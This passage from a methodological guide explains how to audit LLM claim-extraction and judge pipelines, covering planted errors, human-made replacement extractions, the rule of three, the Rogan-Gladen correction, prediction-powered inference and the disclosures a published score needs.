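To test the extractor, the developer adds false statements to a text, runs the extraction and checks whether the output keeps each one intact, omits it, changes its meaning or corrects it. Adding an equal number of true statements shows whether the extractor keeps true and false statements at different rates, which a coverage figure doesn't measure. The false statements should cover both famous and obscure subjects so that the test can expose silent corrections.

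To test the checker, the developer starts with a list of claims that people have confirmed as faithful, then changes or removes one. The checker's *sensitivity* is the share of these errors that it catches. Fox and colleagues used this design, planting single errors in clinical notes.

In *EJAI*, Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) tested a system that answers residents' questions about proposed data centres from a collection of documents, statistics and public comments. Instead of planting errors, they withheld evidence that a question needed, and the system acknowledged the gap in 32 of 33 cases. They were testing how the system writes answers, but the same method works for extraction. With such a small sample, one failure is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 14%.

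Planted errors don't show how common natural errors are. They may also be easier to catch, because a developer tends to plant one clear mistake at a time, while a natural error may be a slight shift in emphasis.

### Replace the extraction

In the last part of the audit, a person reads the source and lists its claims without seeing the extractor's list. The developer then runs both lists through the same search, judge and combining rule, and compares the verdicts.

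Changing only the extraction and comparing the verdicts isolates how much the extraction step contributes to wrong verdicts, because any difference beyond chance must come from the extraction. The other checks can't do this because they count extraction flaws, many of which don't change a verdict. Overall accuracy can't either, because it mixes errors from every stage.

Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, made this kind of replacement in a parse-then-grade pipeline. They tested eight models on travel questions, such as the total price of a group's train tickets, and used Qwen3 30B to extract the answer from each reply. People checked 5,760 extracted answers, 30 for each combination of task, model and test condition, and corrected any that differed from the answer given in the reply. The researchers then graded the original extracted answers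 and the human-checked answers with the same metric.

The parser was right 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the task. Not all of its mistakes affect the grade. For example, if the correct answer is £470 and the parser extracts £450 from a reply that says £460, the reply fails either way.

Suppose that a developer does the same with 200 texts whose correct verdicts are known:

| | Human-made claims: right verdict | Human-made claims: wrong verdict |
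|---|---|---|
| Extracted claims: right verdict | 150 | 6 |
| Extracted claims: wrong verdict | 18 | 26 |

The pipeline got 44 verdicts wrong. With the human-made claims, 18 of these became correct, but 6 correct verdicts became wrong, perhaps because an extraction error had cancelled out a judging error. The net improvement is 12 verdicts, or 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 11 points. The other 26 wrong verdicts stayed wrong, so the developer should look for their causes in the search, the judge or the combining rule.

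Some of the 24 changes may be due to chance, because searches and judges can give different results on the same input. Running the extractor's list through the later stages twice shows how many verdicts change when the claims stay the same.

The people listing claims by hand also need the extractor's instructions on how finely to split the text, since the number of claims alone can change some verdicts. They should write a new list rather than correct the extractor's. *VetScore* corrected only the lists in which its developers had noticed a flaw, so any flaw they missed was in both versions and couldn't affect the comparison.

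### How many checks are enough

If an extractor makes errors at a rate *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent checks is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about *3/n*, an approximation statisticians call the *rule of three*. Finding no errors in 120 checks therefore allows an error rate of up to about 2.5%. A developer needs about 300 checks without an error to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

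Claims from the same sentence often share an error, so they don't count as independent checks. Suppose 120 claims come from 30 sentences, four from each, and the correlation between errors in the same sentence is 0.5. The claims then carry about as much information as 48 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 6%. Amatya and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing at most one claim from each response. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measures how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, and instead resamples whole papers to calculate its confidence intervals.

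The rule of three applies to an extractor's overall error rate. In that case the total number of claims hardly matters, and 300 random checks are about as informative for a million claims as for 10,000. Approving a single text is different. If one of its 40 claims is false and a reviewer checks five at random, the reviewer misses the false one 35 times out of 40, or 87.5% of the time. For a text with *n* claims, *f* of them false, the chance that *b* random checks miss them all is

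*q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)*

where *C(n, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, use this formula to calculate how much a pass is worth. They call this situation *bounded verification*, because the reviewer can check only a limited number of claims. If a share *p* of all texts are free of errors, the chance that a text that passed is one of them is

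*p / (p + (1 − p) · q)*

In the next table, half of the texts have no errors and the other half have two false claims each. The second and third columns assume five checks per text.

| Claims in the text | Chance that a flawed text passes | Chance that a text that passed has no errors | Checks needed to raise that chance to 80% | Checks needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 | 7 |
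| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 | 53 |

Before any checks, a text had a 50% chance of containing no errors. For a text with 80 claims, passing five checks raises that chance to only 53%, so passing is almost no evidence that the text is error-free. Length matters much less if longer texts also contain more errors. When a fifth of the claims in each flawed text are false, the chance after passing is 82% for a text with 10 claims and 76% for one with 80.

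Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on texts they assembled from claims with known labels, and the results matched it closely. A close match was almost guaranteed because the simulated reviewer chose claims at random and never made a mistake. The study is useful as a calculation, but it doesn't show how well real reviewers do.

The same arithmetic applies when the reviewer is looking for claims that are unfaithful to the source, and it explains why even mediocre automatic checks are useful. If one of the 40 claims is unfaithful, a program that reads them all and catches 60% of unfaithful claims will miss it 40% of the time. A perfect reviewer who reads five at random will miss it 87.5% of the time.

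### Correcting for the evaluator's mistakes

An automatic evaluator reports the share of claims that it flags, which is not the share that are wrong. If its error rates are known, a developer can work back to the true rate. Let *q₁* be its sensitivity, here the share of unfaithful claims that it flags, and *q₀* its *specificity*, the share of faithful claims that it leaves alone. If the true error rate is *θ*, the share it flags is

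*p = q₁ · θ + (1 − q₀) · (1 − θ)*

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)*

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) identifies this as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978.

Suppose an evaluator flags 4% of 10,000 claims. People label a random 200 of the same claims and find 12 unfaithful. The evaluator had flagged 7 of those 12, so *q₁* is 0.5833. It had also flagged one of the 188 faithful claims, so *q₀* is 0.9947. The corrected rate is 0.0347/0.578, or 6.0%, which is 1.5 times the rate the evaluator reported.

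The correction works badly if the evaluator is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the denominator is then close to zero, so small errors in *q₀* and *q₁* cause large errors in the result.

Correcting for the evaluator's mistakes also works badly when the extractor makes few errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* uses a classifier that recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs of comments and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. If 1% of an extractor's claims were wrong, an evaluator with these rates would flag about 4% of them all, and most of the flags would be false alarms. With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the true specificity could easily be 98% or 95%. The same 4% would give a corrected error rate of 2.4% if it were 98%, and a negative rate if it were 95%. Measuring a very low error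 rate therefore takes many human labels on faithful claims, to show how often the evaluator flags them by mistake. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a method for dividing the human labels between correct and incorrect examples to make the confidence interval as short as possible.

The error rates also have to hold for the texts they are applied to. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applies its rates to pairs of human reviewers, although its test examples included no such pairs, and calls the assumption that the rates carry over plausible but untested. Error rates can differ even between models. The parser that Kartáč and colleagues used correctly read 98.6% of the replies from Command A but only 93.5% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a single correction for both models would have been wrong for at least one of them.

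### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the automatic result without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. It takes the average of the automatic labels and subtracts the average mistake found in a human-checked sample:

*θ = (average of Ŷ over N items) − (average of Ŷ − Y over M items)*

*Ŷ* is the automatic label, *Y* is the human label, *N* is the number of items with automatic labels, and *M* is the number that people have checked. In the example above, the evaluator missed five unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged one, so its average mistake was (1 − 5)/200, or −2 percentage points. Subtracting this from 4% again gives 6%. The 95% confidence interval is

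*θ ± 1.96 · √(σ²_d/M + σ²_Ŷ/N)*

where *σ²_d* is the variance of the mistakes and *σ²_Ŷ* the variance of the automatic labels. This comes to 6.0% plus or minus 2.4 points. The 200 human labels alone would give 6.0% plus or minus 3.3 points, and getting the same precision from human labels alone would take about 370 of them.

Kartáč and colleagues used this method to correct their scores for parser errors, separately for each task, model and test condition. Each combination had 100 automatic grades and 30 human-checked ones. The 30 human-checked grades alone would give a margin of error of about 14 points either way, at a typical score of 80% and with parser errors affecting 3% of the grades. Adding the automatic grades cuts the margin to about 10 points.

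Thirty checks can also miss the errors completely. If the parser makes a mistake in 3% of replies, 40% of 30-reply samples will contain no mistakes. The formula then makes no correction, although by the rule of three the parser's error rate could be almost 10%. This matters less for the study's main results, which average the eight tasks and so use 240 checks for each model and condition.

The human-checked items must be a random sample. If reviewers choose claims that look suspicious, the average error they measure will be too large. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of the method in AI evaluation assume that earlier results don't influence which items people label, and that newer versions relax this assumption. A developer also needs new human labels for each model they evaluate, but can reuse the Rogan-Gladen rates if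 the evaluator behaves the same way on every model.

### How automatic checks compare with people

Wright and colleagues compared their model's ratings with those of human annotators on 100 examples for each task. The correlation was 0.60 for claim quality and 0.68 for the number of missing claims, while the two annotators' correlations with each other were 0.74 and 0.58. The model therefore seems to have done worse than a person at rating claims, and at least as well at counting missing ones. But with 100 examples, a measured correlation of 0.60 is compatible with a true value from about 0.46 to 0.71, so neither difference is certain. Correlation also doesn't reflect consistent bias, so a model that always found exactly half of the missing claims would correlate perfectly with the true number.

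Simple agreement can be misleading too. For EJAI, Pačes-Wiles and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra judge whether the retrieved evidence supported the claims in the system's answers. They also had people label 185 of the claims.

| Judge | Share of the 185 claims flagged as unsupported | Agreement with human labels | EJAI's score on the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8% | 90.0% | 98.4% |
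| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 85.1% | 90.6% |
| People | 9.5% | 88.6% with each other | – |

People flagged so few claims that a judge approving every claim would have agreed with 90.5% of the human labels, more than either model did. GPT-4o's higher agreement with people therefore doesn't show that it is the better judge. GPT-4o was too lenient, and GPT-6 Astra was probably too strict, since both human raters had accepted 15 of the 18 sampled claims that only it flagged. Reporting only one of the two scores would have hidden how much the result depends on the judge.

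Amatya and colleagues (October 2026) compared VeriScore's labels with human judgments on 300 claims, half labelled "supported" and half "unsupported". Where the two annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. Among these clearer cases, then, about a third of VeriScore's "unsupported" labels were wrong.

These percentages are conditioned on the automatic label, so they can't serve as the sensitivity and specificity in the Rogan-Gladen formula, which are conditioned on the true label. They still allow a rough correction. If VeriScore accepts 40% of a model's claims, the share that the evidence supports is about 0.40 × 0.97 + 0.60 × 0.35, or 60%. This assumes that the disputed claims, which the percentages exclude, are like the rest.

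The last two comparisons tested the judge. They provide little evidence about whether the extracted claims were faithful to the original text, and none about what the extractor left out.

### When the auditor is another model

One objection to automatic auditing is that the auditor is also a language model and may share the extractor's blind spots. If it does, checking a million claims this way would only repeat the same mistakes.

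One response is to use an auditor from a different model family. Zhou and colleagues tested this for their scoring criteria because their judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was also the model behind four of the 18 agents. A judge from another company ranked the agents similarly (rank correlation 0.89), and the original judge favoured agents that used its own model by only 0.11 points out of 100, which could be chance. This is reassuring about the scores, but it doesn't test the extraction, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also did for all the claims. The financial experts who checked the benchmark reviewed the judgements of those claims, but not whether the lists were complete. Models from different companies also share some errors, so changing the auditor can't rule out shared errors in the extraction.

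Planting errors in the extractor's output is a better way to test the auditor, because the developer knows what the errors are without asking any model. If the auditor misses 40 of 100 planted additions, the developer can see that weakness even if the extractor shares it. Some additions must be true facts that a model would know but the source doesn't state, or the test won't cover the blind spot the two models may share. A person should also write some of the additions, since errors written by a model may be the kind that models notice.

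Having people label a sample of claims is the most direct way to account for errors that both the extractor and the auditor model miss. Prediction-powered inference uses these labels to correct the auditor's estimate, so the auditor doesn't have to be accurate or independent of the extractor. If both models overlook the same kind of error, the human labels will differ from the automatic ones, and the correction will include the difference. A poor auditor widens the confidence interval but doesn't bias the estimate. But the sample has to be large enough to contain the error. An error that affects 0.5% of claims has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 200.

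People are also less reliable at judging omissions, as the correlation of 0.58 between Wright and colleagues' annotators suggests. A developer should therefore use samples checked by people mainly to measure distortion and invention. Planted facts are a stronger test for omissions, because nobody has to decide whether the extractor should have included them.

### What a published score should disclose

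Small choices in the extraction step can change a score more than the differences the score is supposed to measure. One model tested by Amatya and colleagues usually answered in a single word, so VeriScore often found no claims in its replies. Counting those replies as zero gave the model a precision of 0.101 on one set of questions, while leaving them out gave 0.781. Readers need to know which rule was used before they can interpret either number.

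A published score should therefore come with the following:

- the extracting model, its version and its full prompt, together with the stored claims
- the average number of claims per text, the number of texts that produced none, and how the score treats them
- the share of the text that a filter removed, and whether anyone checked the filter
- separate error rates for unfaithful claims and missing facts, with the number of checks and who made them
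- the evaluator's error rates against human labels, and the score under a second evaluator
- the number of verdicts that changed when people replaced the extraction, and the number that changed when the pipeline simply ran again

Some studies already disclose part of this. *AgenticFinBench* prints its complete extraction prompt. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues report both judges' scores and acknowledge that they did not validate the step that separates factual statements from interpretive ones, which are excluded from the score. That step excluded about 8% of the statements in EJAI's ordinary answers but about 27% when two AI personas debated a question, so a fault in it could affect one score much more than the other.

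The main results from the invented figures above would fit in three sentences: "We estimate that 6.0% of the 10,000 extracted claims are unfaithful to the source (95% interval 3.6% to 8.4%, from 200 human labels). In 200 other texts, using human-made claims corrected 18 wrong verdicts and made 6 right ones wrong. We did not measure omissions."
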